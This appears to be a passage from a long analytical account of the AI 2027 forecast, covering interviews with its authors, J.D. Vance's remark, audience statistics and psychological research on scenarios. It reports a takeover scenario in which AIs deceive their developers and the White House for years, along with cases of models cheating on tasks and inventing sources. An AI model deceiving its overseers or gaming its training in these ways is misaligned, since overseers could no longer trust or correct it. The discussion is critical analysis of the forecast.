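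## April and May 2025: interviews with the authors and with JD Vance

Six weeks after Roose's column, Kokotajlo gave a later date than he had given Roose. On 15 May 2025 Douthat interviewed him for *Interesting Times*, a *New York Times* Opinion podcast. Early in the transcript, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), Kokotajlo interrupts his description of the scenario to say that his guess is now "more like 2028 instead of 2027". Douthat replies that an extra year of human civilisation is very exciting. The interview still ran under a headline about total AI domination in 2027.

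Kokotajlo did not tell Douthat which event he expected in 2028. He had been more specific on 15 April in *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (2025), a *Lawfare* podcast interview with him and Lifland. He told the host, the law scholar Kevin Frazier, that he saw a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman coder by early 2028, about a year later than one appears in the scenario. If the later milestones followed at the scenario's pace, superintelligence would arrive around the end of 2028.

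### Robot factories in one year or in ten

Douthat was most sceptical about how quickly AI could change the physical world. He had just watched a video of advanced robots struggling to open a refrigerator door. Kokotajlo answered that superintelligences would design the robots and would learn more than people do from each experiment. Douthat, who had written about zoning, pointed out that a robot factory also needs land and supply chains, and that people control both. He bet that it would take five to ten years to get from a superintelligence working out how to build a robot plumber to "tons and tons" of factories making them.

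Kokotajlo thought this reasonable but expected it to go substantially faster, because governments would remove obstacles. He asked Douthat to imagine a president whose superintelligences say they could transform the economy in one year without red tape, or in ten years with it, while China faces the same choice. In AI 2027, the president responds by creating special economic zones with no regulation. Kokotajlo argued that a country that held its AI back for a year might face a rival able to defeat its air force and shoot down its nuclear missiles.

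This answers the zoning objection well, because it gives a government a strong motive to waive its own rules. But it is a poor answer to the supply-chain objection, because the one-year figure in Kokotajlo's example comes from the superintelligences, and that figure is what he and Douthat disagreed about.

Later in the interview, he cited the Second World War as evidence. The United States had converted car factories to make bombers over a couple of years, and he thought a superintelligence might convert them to make robots in six months to a year. Alexander had given a fuller version on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in the episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, the day AI 2027 came out. He said the wartime conversion was the fastest the team could find. It took about three years from the first decision to a rate of one bomber an hour, even though the people in charge made a lot of silly mistakes.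 The team guessed that a superintelligence with government help could do it three times as fast, in one year. By then it would be making a million robots a month, which Alexander estimated was roughly four times Tesla's output of cars.

Patel objected that a bomber was much simpler than a humanoid robot. Alexander replied that the factories of the time were simpler too. The wartime conversion is a precedent for a rich country retooling quickly under threat, but it supports an estimate of three years. The claim that a superintelligence could do it three times faster rests on a guess about how many of the wartime mistakes it would avoid.

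Kokotajlo also asked Patel for his own estimate of when the robot economy could keep running if every human died, assuming that superintelligence exists in early 2028 and that the president is eager to use it. Patel said maybe 2040. His reasons differed from Douthat's. He doubted that inventors work from a plan, since people built steam engines before anyone had a theory of thermodynamics, and he thought new technology often depends on progress in unrelated industries. If curing cancer requires simulating a cell, he suggested, a million superintelligences in the 1960s would first have had to spend decades developing computer chips.

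Kokotajlo agreed that superintelligences would need to learn by doing, and said he and Patel differed only on whether this would take about one year or ten. He defended the shorter figure by arguing that a better mind learns more from each attempt. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how much more, and if the advantage is modest, Patel's figure would be closer to the truth.

Near the end of the Douthat interview, Kokotajlo made an argument that would hold for either number. He described a five-year transformation throughout which the White House and the companies trust AIs that are deceiving them. The extra four years, he said, would help only if somebody used them to turn the situation around. Douthat did not pursue this and moved to his closing question.

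The argument makes the speed of construction less important, but it requires the deception to last much longer. Patel had questioned in April whether such a deception could last. He said clever people who lie get caught because it is hard to keep a false story consistent. Among millions of AIs, some copy cut off from the others would have to improvise and would give the plan away. Kokotajlo pointed out that in the scenario researchers do find warning signs, and that in the race ending the company carries on because the evidence is inconclusive and China is close behind. Over five years, though, leaders would have to make that choice repeatedly as evidence accumulated. Alexander gave a reason to think they might keep carrying on. He said that ten years earlier people would have called an AI that lied a clear sign of danger, but now AIs lie all the time and everyone explains it as a quirk of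 training.

### Where unintended goals come from

Douthat asked how an AI could acquire goals that nobody gave it. Kokotajlo answered that ordinary software might contain a line of code that specifies its goal, but a neural network probably doesn't. Any goals it has emerge from circuits that grew in response to training. He compared this with a call centre worker, who seems to want to solve the caller's problem but may care more about whatever determines their pay. He said training in AI 2027 works the same way and leaves the AIs caring about success, science, cooperation with their own copies and appearing to be good.

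This is a clear account of how an AI's goals could differ from its developers' intentions. Concluding that such an AI would kill everyone takes much more argument, and for most of it Douthat substituted a joke about exterminating rabbits that make it harder to grow carrots. An AI could care too much about success and still place some value on people, or have goals so muddled that it never pursued any of them to the end.

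Patel pressed harder, observing that AI systems had become more reliable as they became more intelligent and asking why that would reverse. Alexander distinguished two kinds of failure. Some early models misbehaved because they could not understand their training. Developers had taught GPT-3 to avoid controversial questions, and it responded to "are bugs real?" as if the question were whether God was real. More intelligent models stopped making that mistake. Other failures happen because training rewards the wrong thing. If raters prefer answers with sources but never check that the sources exist, they teach the model to invent sources, and a more intelligent model will learn this at least as well. Alexander expected such failures to get worse as companies rewarded agents for finishing tasks quickly.

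The distinction answers Patel's objection, because it explains how reliability could improve for years and then decline. It does not establish that the decline will end in catastrophe. Alexander told Patel he had not completely ruled out AI turning out roughly aligned by default, and he put the chance of doom at about 20 per cent, while Kokotajlo put it at 70. Kokotajlo added that the team had several hypotheses about what goals the AIs would develop and had picked one for the story. Douthat's audience heard little of this uncertainty in his interview, where the scenario described was one in which the company chooses the easy fix and the AIs eventually kill all the humans.

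### Lies, mistakes and the politics of disaster

Kokotajlo told Douthat that current chatbots often lie. Douthat thought most users experienced this as the AI making mistakes. He cited a recent *Times* report that the newest models were better at mathematics but made things up more often, and asked whether such "hallucinations" were a form of the deception Kokotajlo feared. He also hoped they might be a sign that progress would run into limits.

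Kokotajlo replied that lies are a subset of hallucinations. He said the vast majority of hallucinations are probably mistakes, and he used the word "lie" only when there was evidence that the AI knew a statement was false. This was a useful correction, but he gave Douthat no example of such evidence. He and Alexander had given Patel some examples. OpenAI researchers had found models writing "let's hack" in their reasoning before cheating on a task. Alexander also recalled a study in which researchers identified a pattern of activity inside a model that accompanied deliberate dishonesty, and found the same pattern when the model invented sources.

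He agreed that the path to superintelligence would not be smooth, but he did not really address Douthat's hope about limits. He turned instead to an obstacle that interested him more, AIs learning to satisfy the measure of success without doing what their developers wanted. He was glad this was already happening, because companies had a couple of years to look for a real fix. He left open whether unreliability would make progress slower than forecast.

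Drawing on his experience of politics, Douthat then said that governments are bad at regulating against dangers that nobody has suffered yet. He asked whether someone who wants limits on AI should therefore root for a smaller disaster, in which an AI system makes a mistake and people die. Kokotajlo would not hope for deaths, but he agreed about governments and said this was why the situation was so frightening, since it would be too late to learn from an AI takeover once it had happened. The small failures already visible, such as a chatbot lying about a link, could help scientists but would never lead a legislature to act.

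Kokotajlo had no answer to this objection. If Douthat is right, the slowdown ending is less likely than it looks, because in it a committee acts on circumstantial evidence before anyone has been hurt. Patel had raised the same difficulty, citing a Washington journalist's view that political leaders were not at all awake to the possibility of AGI. Kokotajlo told him that in the scenario the leading company deliberately frightens the president with demonstrations in early 2027, because hiding its progress would be risky and an alarmed president might cut red tape for it. This is a believable account of how a government might start paying attention, but a company that alarms the president in order to go faster is unlikely to bring about the regulation Douthat had in mind.

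### Consciousness and the limits of intelligence

Douthat had noticed that AI researchers often say consciousness is irrelevant to their forecasts and then slip into language that implies it. He thought consciousness might matter, because an AI that could examine its own thinking might notice its mistakes, and one with a sense of its own destiny seemed more likely to turn on people than one that pursued research for its own sake.

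Kokotajlo, who trained as a philosopher, separated an AI's behaviour and abilities from the question of whether it has real experiences. He said a superintelligence would act as though it had goals and feelings, and people would believe that it did. He thought most philosophers would say that it probably had experiences too, though he admitted this was controversial. He also expected AIs to have the capacity to reflect that Douthat had described, because companies would train them to be very good at every task, and that requires being able to ask how they might be wrong. He said that if this capacity is consciousness, the AIs will be conscious.

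This reply is adequate for the forecast, because the scenario requires AIs that can examine their own reasoning, whether or not they feel anything. But it holds only if the training succeeds, which Douthat's point about hallucinations had put in doubt.

Douthat then asked what intelligence can achieve on its own. An AI slightly better than an advertising agency at selling Coca-Cola would be impressive, he said, but would not be able to control a democracy as a result. Kokotajlo completely agreed that each ability had to be considered separately, but his example, the bomber factories, was about manufacturing, and Douthat had asked about persuasion. The race ending depends on persuasion at least as much as on manufacturing, since Agent-5 gains its power through its advice. Kokotajlo's earlier picture of a president reading brilliant forecasts explains why a leader might listen, but not why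 nobody else in a large and quarrelsome government would stop him.

Douthat also argued that people might prefer human workers. A robot plumber might never be much better than a human one, he said, and he would keep hiring a human research assistant even if an AI was better in some respects, because he was stubborn. Kokotajlo said this was hard to predict and repeated that the team's best guess was the pace in AI 2027. He could have added that preferences like Douthat's would keep some plumbers in work but have little bearing on an AI takeover carried out through armies and factories.

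Even the happier ending troubled Douthat, who thought it incompatible with representative democracy because power would go to a small group of AI experts and officials. Kokotajlo said it was worse than that, because control would by default belong to whoever commanded the AIs, at present the chief executives of the companies. He argued that rulers have always depended on their people for wealth and soldiers, and that with superintelligence they no longer would. He hoped for checks and balances like those that keep the American army under civilian control. That comparison is weaker than he made it sound, because soldiers are citizens who can refuse an order, and by his own argument an army of AIs would remove that protection.

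### What Patel and Frazier asked

Patel spent much of his interview on the intelligence explosion itself, which Douthat never questioned. He began by saying how improbable it sounded, and asked why anyone should start by giving it more than a 0.01 per cent chance. Alexander replied that there was no neutral starting point. He argued that AI had improved steadily for years, so anyone who forecasts that nothing dramatic will happen must explain why the improvement would stop. He added that humanity already makes progress perhaps a thousand times faster than it did in the Stone Age.

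Alexander's answer is persuasive against someone who expects progress to halt, but Patel doubted that it would suddenly accelerate. A person can expect progress to continue at its old speed without claiming that anything will stop it.

Patel then argued that computing power seemed scarcer than talent at AI companies, so a million artificial researchers would add little. Friends at the companies had told him that only 20 or 30 people made the core discoveries in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. If more researchers would help a great deal, he said, Google would move its best engineers onto the problem and OpenAI would hire every mathematics PhD from Harvard, but neither had done so.

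Kokotajlo accepted nearly all of this. His team already assumed massive diminishing returns from adding more minds. In the model, each AI's thinking speed rises from about 20 to 90 times a human's, but the added speed soon stops helping too. By mid-2027, only computing power for experiments and the taste to choose them well still matter. The remaining disagreement is therefore about taste. If AI can acquire much better taste than the best people, Patel's evidence about hiring doesn't apply, because no company could ever have hired such a researcher. But the explosion stalls if taste comes only from long experience of slow experiments. The evidence available in April 2025 was not enough to settle which view was right.

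He also doubted that hundreds of thousands of AIs could work together straight away, since no human bureaucracy ever has. People took thousands of years to develop institutions such as the joint-stock company. Alexander replied that copies of one AI would share the same goals, as ants in a colony do, and could borrow existing human institutions. Kokotajlo added that AIs thinking at 50 times human speed would gain 250 years of experience in five years. But the scenario gives them six to eight months, or 25 to 33 years at that speed. That may be enough to fix an organisation if the AIs have a good model to copy, though Kokotajlo conceded it might take 18 months.

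Some of Patel's points are now out of date. He asked why models that had read almost everything had never combined two facts into a new discovery, which was a fair question in April 2025. A point he made near the end of the policy discussion has lasted better. He compared the scenario to a hash function, a computing procedure in which a tiny change to the input gives a completely different output. He argued that if a small change in one assumption leads to a very different world, governments should avoid drastic measures, such as nationalising the AI companies, that make sense in only one version of the story. Kokotajlo and Alexander agreed with the principle and said it was why they favoured transparency and protection for whistleblowers. They did not say how much of their ending would still hold if a few of the assumptions changed.

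Frazier's interview was shorter and gentler, and more concerned with method. Lifland explained how a superhuman coder would help even if computing power stayed scarce. Researchers skip some valuable experiments because the code would take too long to write, and they waste others because a bug means they were testing the wrong thing. A superhuman coder could write the code for the first kind quickly and check the second kind for bugs before running them. Kokotajlo described workshops in which people wrote out their own expectations year by year. Several could not fill a fifteen-year gap before the arrival of superintelligence, so they shortened their forecasts. Their earlier expectations may have been vague, or writing a vivid story may have made delays harder to imagine.

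Frazier was the only one of the three hosts to ask Kokotajlo about Ali Farhadi's complaint that the forecast lacked scientific evidence. Kokotajlo asked whether anyone could point to something remotely as good, and invited critics to write their own scenarios. This was a weak reply, since the best available forecast can still have little evidence behind it. He had given a much better answer a few minutes earlier, when he described new tests that give an AI eight hours to work on an engineering problem. He said that if recent trends continued, AI would do such tasks reliably within a year or two. He admitted that such a system would probably still fall short of a superhuman coder.

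### Three reasons to take the forecast seriously

The day after his interview, Douthat sent *Times* subscribers a newsletter with three reasons to take Kokotajlo's forecast seriously. The first was that aggressive predictions, including Kokotajlo's from 2021, had the better record.

Patel had heard the same argument and disputed it. He said that after ChatGPT appeared, some credible people had expected capable agents almost immediately, but every stage had turned out harder than the strongest optimists thought. Alexander answered by citing surveys in which AI experts had predicted that some achievements would take years, although they came within months or had already happened. He also cited Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, where the expected date of AGI had moved from about 2050 to about 2030 in five years. The surveys are better evidence because their predictions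 can be compared with actual events, while the shift on Metaculus shows only that forecasters changed their minds about something that had not yet happened.

Douthat was right that cautious forecasts had a poor record, but that record covered how soon AI would acquire particular skills. Nobody had a record of predicting what happens when AI takes over AI research. That pattern of caution being wrong also failed to hold, in a small way, in 2025, when AI progressed more slowly than AI 2027 had forecast.

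Douthat's second reason was that slower change would still bring milder versions of two problems in the forecast: a growing sense that people are obsolete, and the possibility of a great disaster if AI systems run amok. This is hard to dispute, so it is little evidence for or against AI 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree with it and still reject every date in the scenario. It is also hard to reconcile with what Douthat had said to Kokotajlo the day before. If governments regulate only after a disaster, a moderate one might lead them to prevent the worst, and slower change would then produce a different future rather than a milder version of the forecast.

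The newsletter's last reason was that many of the rich and powerful people running AI companies share these radical visions, as hopes or fears. The interviews support this. Kokotajlo told Frazier that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were founded on the idea of building superintelligence, and that their founders had discussed both utopia and extinction. He told Douthat that emails released in a lawsuit showed OpenAI's founders arguing over who would control the company. The founders claimed to have started it to prevent an AGI dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. When Douthat asked whether the industry's leaders expected AI to supersede the human race, Kokotajlo said they definitely did, though he thought most of them pictured people relaxing with margaritas while AI ran everything.

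These beliefs help predict what the companies will try to do. Lifland made a similar point when he told Frazier that the industry's focus on coding was already more an observation than a forecast. The beliefs are much weaker evidence that the companies will succeed. Kokotajlo learned much of what he knows at OpenAI, so his agreement with its leaders is hardly independent. An online critic made this point in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, writing that leaving OpenAI proved he disagreed with it about something serious, but that he might still have taken most of his assumptions from it. Douthat claimed only that the beliefs were worth knowing about even if they were deluded, and he was right about that.

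### JD Vance

Douthat's next guest was JD Vance, the American vice president. They met in Rome the day after Pope Leo XIV's inauguration, and the episode appeared on 21 May. Most of *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025) is about immigration, trade and Vance's Catholicism. They discuss AI for a few minutes near the end.

Douthat mentioned that his last guest had prophesied imminent doom, and asked Vance how likely an economic revolution was and how much he worried about AI's other effects. Vance was fairly relaxed about jobs. He said that there were more bank tellers than when the cash machine was invented, doing somewhat different work, and he expected lorry drivers to get more sleep and better wages. Douthat remarked that this implied slower change than others were predicting, and Vance agreed. The bank teller example does not address Kokotajlo's argument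 that AGI could also do whatever new work people moved into.

Vance worried more about AI's effects outside the economy. Young people were already dating less, and he feared that millions of teenagers would grow attached to chatbots designed to hold their attention and then find real people disappointing. He also thought the world might soon have no cybersecurity, which would leave bank accounts unsafe. "I'm worried about this stuff," he said. "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He had not listened to the podcast, but Douthat told him that if he had read the paper, he had got the gist.

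Vance did not name AI 2027, but the guest was Kokotajlo, so the paper was almost certainly that one. Axios' *First look* (2026) later stated as fact that Vance had read it. Vance did not say what he thought of it, whether he believed its dates, or which of his worries came from it. One of those worries, that chatbots keep teenagers from dating, is not part of its scenario.

Douthat then asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and raised the arms race as a difficulty. Vance said he didn't know. If the United States paused and China did not, he said, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". He then said that the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI but the Church was, and that he hoped Pope Leo would provide it.

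*se gyges response to ai 2027* cited the Vance interview as a sign that readers took AI 2027 for a cautionary tale about competing with China, whatever its authors intended. The transcript only weakly supports this reading. Douthat brought up the arms race, and American politicians had worried about falling behind China in AI long before April 2025. Vance never connected his answer about a pause to anything he had read.

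Vance's answer was also close to what Kokotajlo had told Patel on the day of release. Kokotajlo thought that if America slowed down alone, China would take the lead, which would be terrible, but that if America raced flat out, it would lose control of its AIs. Vance raised the first concern but said nothing specific about losing control, and Douthat did not ask a follow-up question.

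## Why a dated story reached so many readers

Less than seven weeks after Kokotajlo's paper AI 2027 was published, Vance told Douthat that he had read it. The paper already had a large audience, but most of the people it eventually reached had not yet heard of it.

### The size of the audience

In a post that spring, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that almost a million people had visited the website in the first few weeks and that 166,000 had watched their interview with Patel. By 13 December 2025 the scenario had more than 9 million views, according to Lightcone Infrastructure, the Berkeley nonprofit that built the site. One visitor can produce many views, so the visitor and view counts can't be compared directly.

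Lightcone also counted many hundreds of news stories in over a dozen languages. It estimated that around 100 million people had read or watched something about the scenario, but did not explain how it reached that figure. The estimate appeared in an appeal for about $2 million in donations. Lightcone claimed around 30 per cent of the credit for the scenario's impact in the same appeal, so it had an incentive to believe the impact was large.

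The video audience is easier to check because YouTube displays view counts. The most popular video about AI 2027 came from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit concerned about risks from AI. Its video team expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views. By late December 2025, about five months after release, the video had 8.9 million. The next most popular had about 4 million.

In 2026 Rodriguez and Cox described AI 2027 as "read by millions". That may be true, but these figures don't establish it. The scenario is 71 pages long as a PDF, and page views don't measure how far people read. Viewers of the 80,000 Hours video watched an average of about ten of its roughly 35 minutes, so many probably never reached either ending.

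The scenario attracted much less interest in China, so a near date was evidently not enough to draw a large audience. A thread about it on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, got about 155,000 views within days, but most other Chinese posts from the first week got very few, and a full translation made with Google's Gemini had 105. An article on two large news sites kept the dates but removed everything about China from the timeline, including the theft of the model and the arms race.

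### A planned launch

The authors wanted a large audience and prepared for one. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that part of the motivation was to "wake up the world". The heads of AI companies were saying they would build superintelligence within a few years, and he thought people could easily dismiss this as marketing, although many researchers at the companies believed it. AI 2027 opens with a similar point, that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. An editor who thought the 2027 date absurd could therefore still see a reason to cover the forecast.

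The AI Futures Project credits Alexander with the fun parts of the text and the other authors with the boring parts. Alexander rarely appears on podcasts, but he joined Kokotajlo on Patel's. In *Introducing AI 2027*, he said he hoped his celebrity would get people to listen to Kokotajlo, and compared himself to a concerned Hollywood actor discussing a famine with an aid expert.

Patel's podcast and Roose's column appeared on the day of release. In the following weeks Kokotajlo went on *Hard Fork*, a *New York Times* technology podcast, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show. Members of the team gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Nate Silver and Maria Konnikova, writers and poker players, discussed the scenario on their podcast. They mostly summarised it, and their strongest criticism concerned whether an AI could manipulate people effectively.

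Three Lightcone staff designed and built the website. A panel of figures beside the text changes as the reader scrolls. By late 2026 in the story, it shows OpenBrain's annual revenue at $35 billion and AI's share of American power capacity at 2.5 per cent. When Kokotajlo copied the first half of the story to LessWrong, an online forum that Lightcone runs, he urged people to read it on the website instead because of the panel.

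Lightcone believes that its website design contributed hugely to the scenario's reach, and other teams have since asked it for similar sites. It later worked on the website and marketing for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's 2025 book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, but Lightcone judged that it did not become quite as prominent as AI 2027. The smaller response to a similar warning from the same designers suggests that design was only part of the explanation, though the comparison is rough because readers had to buy the book and could read the scenario for free.

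Kokotajlo's history also helped. The *New York Times* had already reported his refusal to sign OpenAI's agreement, so journalists knew who he was before he had a scenario to promote. The scenario's promoters also made the most of his 2021 post. Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then conceded that this was not literally true and listed some of the mistakes. Alexander also dated the post to two years before ChatGPT, though the gap was about fifteen months.

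The earlier coverage became a reason for more coverage. In July 2025, 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* introduced the video by mentioning Douthat's interview and Vance's remark, and gave Kokotajlo's record and Lifland's forecasting rank as reasons to take the scenario seriously. A year later, Axios also mentioned Vance when it introduced the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Because this kind of attention accumulates, a document that gets early coverage can end up far better known than others that are just as interesting.

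### What the date and the plot added

The effect of AI 2027's date and plot on its reach has to be inferred, mostly from how people used them. Douthat used both when he introduced Kokotajlo on *Interesting Times*. He told listeners that a machine god might be with them by 2027, "which is just around the corner", and that it might bring a strange utopia or threaten to kill everyone. That gave him a deadline and two possible outcomes in two sentences. A probability distribution over the arrival of AGI would have better summarized what the authors believed, but it would have been harder to introduce.

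A date also lets people bet. The authors invited sceptics to do so and confirmed two bets within weeks. Diego Basch staked $100 at even odds that no AI would reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that AI 2027 would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 post, and stands to win $100 if he is right in April 2028 and lose $800 if he is wrong. Most of the offers were essentially about whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028, so the authors were soon looking for more variety.

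AI 2027 also made smaller predictions that were just as easy to check. One was that only 4 per cent of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in a Gallup poll in 2027. The forecasters defended this figure by noting that climate change had recently scored 1 per cent. But few people argue about a Gallup percentage, and most of the bets were on the main date.

The plot gave readers something to rewrite, which a table of median forecasts probably would not have done. A reader called Yitzi published an alternative timeline in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. The authors had hoped someone would do this.

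The 80,000 Hours videos provide some better evidence, because the team soon made a second one, about the episode in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler. The two videos had the same presenter, a similar cinematic style and similar costs, about $160,000 and $174,000 including staff time. The second had 2.7 million views by late December, a great success for a new channel but less than a third of the first video's total. The first had been out for three months longer, though by then both were attracting few new viewers.

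The team thought their first video, about AI 2027, succeeded partly because its story form compelled people to keep watching. Their own figures give this little support. Viewers watched an average of 29 per cent of it and 35 per cent of the second video, about Grok, and people who saw the second advertised on YouTube were more likely to click on it. The team also thought that people shared the first video more. Links from outside YouTube brought in 4 per cent of its views (about 356,000), against 1.1 per cent (about 30,000) for the second, but this difference is a small part of the gap of 6.2 million views between the videos. Most of that gap must have arisen within YouTube, perhaps because its recommendation system reached a much larger group of people interested in the first video's subject.

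Videos about AI 2027 also succeeded on other channels. One from the BBC World Service did unusually well for the BBC, and one by a YouTuber called Mithuna was 8.1 times as successful as her average. The presenters and styles differed, so the scenario itself was probably part of the attraction. The evidence is incomplete, because 80,000 Hours was listing successes and may not have heard of videos that failed. It also doesn't show whether the date, the plot, or the prospect of human extinction attracted viewers.

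### Two earlier essays with similar claims

Both texts that Roose classed as manifestos appeared in 2024, and they help show which parts of AI 2027 were new. The date had already appeared in *Situational Awareness*, published that June, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He extended trends in computing power and algorithms, expected automated AI research to compress a decade of progress into a year or less, and warned that China would steal the models. His argument was very close to the one behind AI 2027, which came out ten months later.

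AI 2027 was also launched in much the same way as Aschenbrenner's essays. Aschenbrenner had recently left OpenAI on bad terms, he published the essays on a website built for them, and Patel released a long interview with him at the same time. The essays were widely discussed in Silicon Valley and Washington. An insider, a near date and a friendly podcast were therefore enough to interest people who already followed AI.

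Readers have to follow the argument in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* to repeat it, but they can retell the story of Agent-4 in AI 2027 without understanding the progress multiplier. That may be why AI 2027 spread so well on video and among people with no interest in computing trends. There is no audience figure for *Situational Awareness* that would allow a proper comparison, and the public was also paying more attention to AI in 2025 than in 2024.

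Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, gave an even earlier date. He wrote that what he calls powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. Most of the essay is about benefits, including his expectation that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He deliberately avoided what he saw as the science-fiction tone of many discussions of radical futures, and he told no story about how the technology would arrive. People read the essay partly because he ran Anthropic. AI 2027 had no author in such a position, so it had more need of a story.

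### Experiments on detail and imagination

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how stories affect judgements of probability. The best-known work, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), concerns the rule that two events together can never be more probable than one of them alone. In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who had cared deeply about discrimination, and asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85 per cent chose the second.

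Another of their experiments is closer to the case of AI 2027 because it involved professionals making forecasts. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, many of whom used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and the suspension together.

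The second group gave the less probable event more than three times the probability. The invasion gave them a reason for the break in relations, while the first group had to think of one themselves. A similar pair of questions about oil produced a smaller gap. The average estimate was 0.22 per cent for a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption, and 0.36 per cent for the same fall with a dramatic rise in prices. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that the gap was smaller because anyone who imagines a large fall in consumption thinks of high prices anyway.

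AI 2027 gives reasons for its events throughout. The theft of Agent-2 explains why the two countries arm themselves, and their rivalry explains why the committee keeps using Agent-4. If the experiments apply here, a reader may find the race ending more probable than the claim that AI will kill humanity by 2030, although it cannot be more probable because it includes that claim.

The authors' reply to Yitzi shows the same rule working in the opposite direction. They argued that if a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest each had a 30 per cent chance, each would be less likely than not, so none belonged in a story built from the most likely next step. But if the three are independent, the chance of at least one happening is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 66 per cent. Scenario writers can therefore have a good reason to leave out each delay and still produce a story that runs faster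 than they expect events to move.

John Carroll's 1978 paper *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* tested whether merely imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, he asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group was then more likely than the other to predict the result it had imagined.

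Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In 1985 Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Students who had to picture familiar symptoms, such as muscle aches and headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who had to picture vague or unfamiliar ones, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. AI 2027 includes events that most people can imagine, such as a stolen file or a divided committee, but its treaty negotiated between two dishonest superintelligences is much harder to picture and may make some readers more sceptical.

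None of these experiments used a text resembling AI 2027. The participants in Istanbul answered short questions about countries they knew well, and Carroll's had two familiar candidates to choose from. The experiments also measured belief, whereas the scenario's popularity shows only that people paid attention to it. Roose and Douthat gave it a great deal of attention without accepting its dates. To find out what the story form contributed, researchers would have to give some people the scenario and others the same claims without the plot or dates, then compare what each group believed and what they passed on to friends.

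### Two warnings of February 2026

Two other texts about AI spread very widely in February 2026, and comparing them with AI 2027 helps show whether a text needs dates and a plot to become popular. One of them, *Something Big Is Happening*, an essay by the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer, has neither a plot nor a timetable of future events. Shumer described his experience with the latest models, one of which seemed to him to show something like judgement and taste, and urged people to start using AI tools before the changes reached their jobs. The essay reportedly had more than 80 million views, many times the figure for AI 2027's website. A view on social media may be only a glance, so the difference in readership may be much smaller, but the essay clearly became popular without a story about the future.

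*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, by James van Geelen and Alap Shah of the financial newsletter Citrini Research, is much more like AI 2027. It has a year in its title and describes a chain of events in which AI agents replace well-paid workers, who then stop spending. American unemployment rises to 10.2 per cent, the S&P 500 share index falls 38 per cent from its peak, and mortgages and private loans start to fail. Millions of people viewed it online, and shares in some large technology and financial companies reportedly fell in response.

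Van Geelen and Shah had called their work a thought exercise and warned that it was not a prediction. Investors who did not believe the whole story could still reasonably have sold shares if they now thought one part of it was more likely, or if they expected other investors to be frightened. The Citrini report is good evidence that a dated story can attract attention, but its readers also had money at stake, and a plain research note about the same danger might have worried them too.

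In *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*, the journalist Mike Pearl (2026) put the Citrini report and AI 2027 in the same category. He drew on his experience of writing a book of hypothetical scenarios. He had told his readers not to base decisions on it, but some still asked him for advice. He concluded that frightening ideas stick and that the written word is the best medium for scaring people. The first conclusion fits the reception of all three texts, since Shumer's essay also frightened people about their jobs. The second is doubtful, because a single video about AI 2027 had nearly as many views as the scenario's own website.

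Pearl's immediate subject was *Europe 2031*, a story by eight researchers, policy specialists and investors about a Europe that falls behind in AI. It opens with a woman named Caroline splashing cold water on her face in a Washington bathroom, and she later fails to persuade Europe to act in time. Pearl was alarmed more by who had read the story than by how many people had. He cited a *Guardian* report that members of the European Parliament had read it and that it had informed unofficial talks between Britain and Germany. People who wrote about AI 2027's influence also focused more on who had read it than on how many had. Lightcone, 80,000 Hours, Axios and Pearl all mentioned that Vance had read it, but only Lightcone and 80,000 Hours gave any audience figures.

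## Spring 2025: the charge that it was science fiction presented as forecasting

Gary Marcus published a long critique of AI 2027 in May 2025, after Vance mentioned having read the scenario. Marcus called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He thought its presentation gave a story authority it had not earned, that AI 2027 never explained how anyone would build the AIs it described, and that the whole sequence of events was wildly improbable. He also thought the scenario helped the companies it was meant to slow down.

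### A thriller with graphs

Marcus found the text written like a thriller but "crafted to look like science", with interactive graphs and many citations, and compared it to Michael Crichton's novels. The novelist Ewan Morrison helped him identify the literary techniques. The language starts neutral and later becomes emotional about the AIs. Where the technical account gets thin, the story moves to Washington, so readers learn that the president has seen Agent-3 in a briefing but not how Agent-3 works. A later newsletter, *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast*, similarly criticised the forecast for "mathiness", the use of equations to make speculation look rigorous.

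The panel of figures beside the text is the best example. By October 2027 it puts OpenBrain's revenue at $191 billion a year and its value at $8 trillion, in the same format as the figures for 2025. The authors thought their predictions stopped being anywhere near robust in April 2027, but a reader scrolling down the page sees no sign that the later figures are much more speculative.

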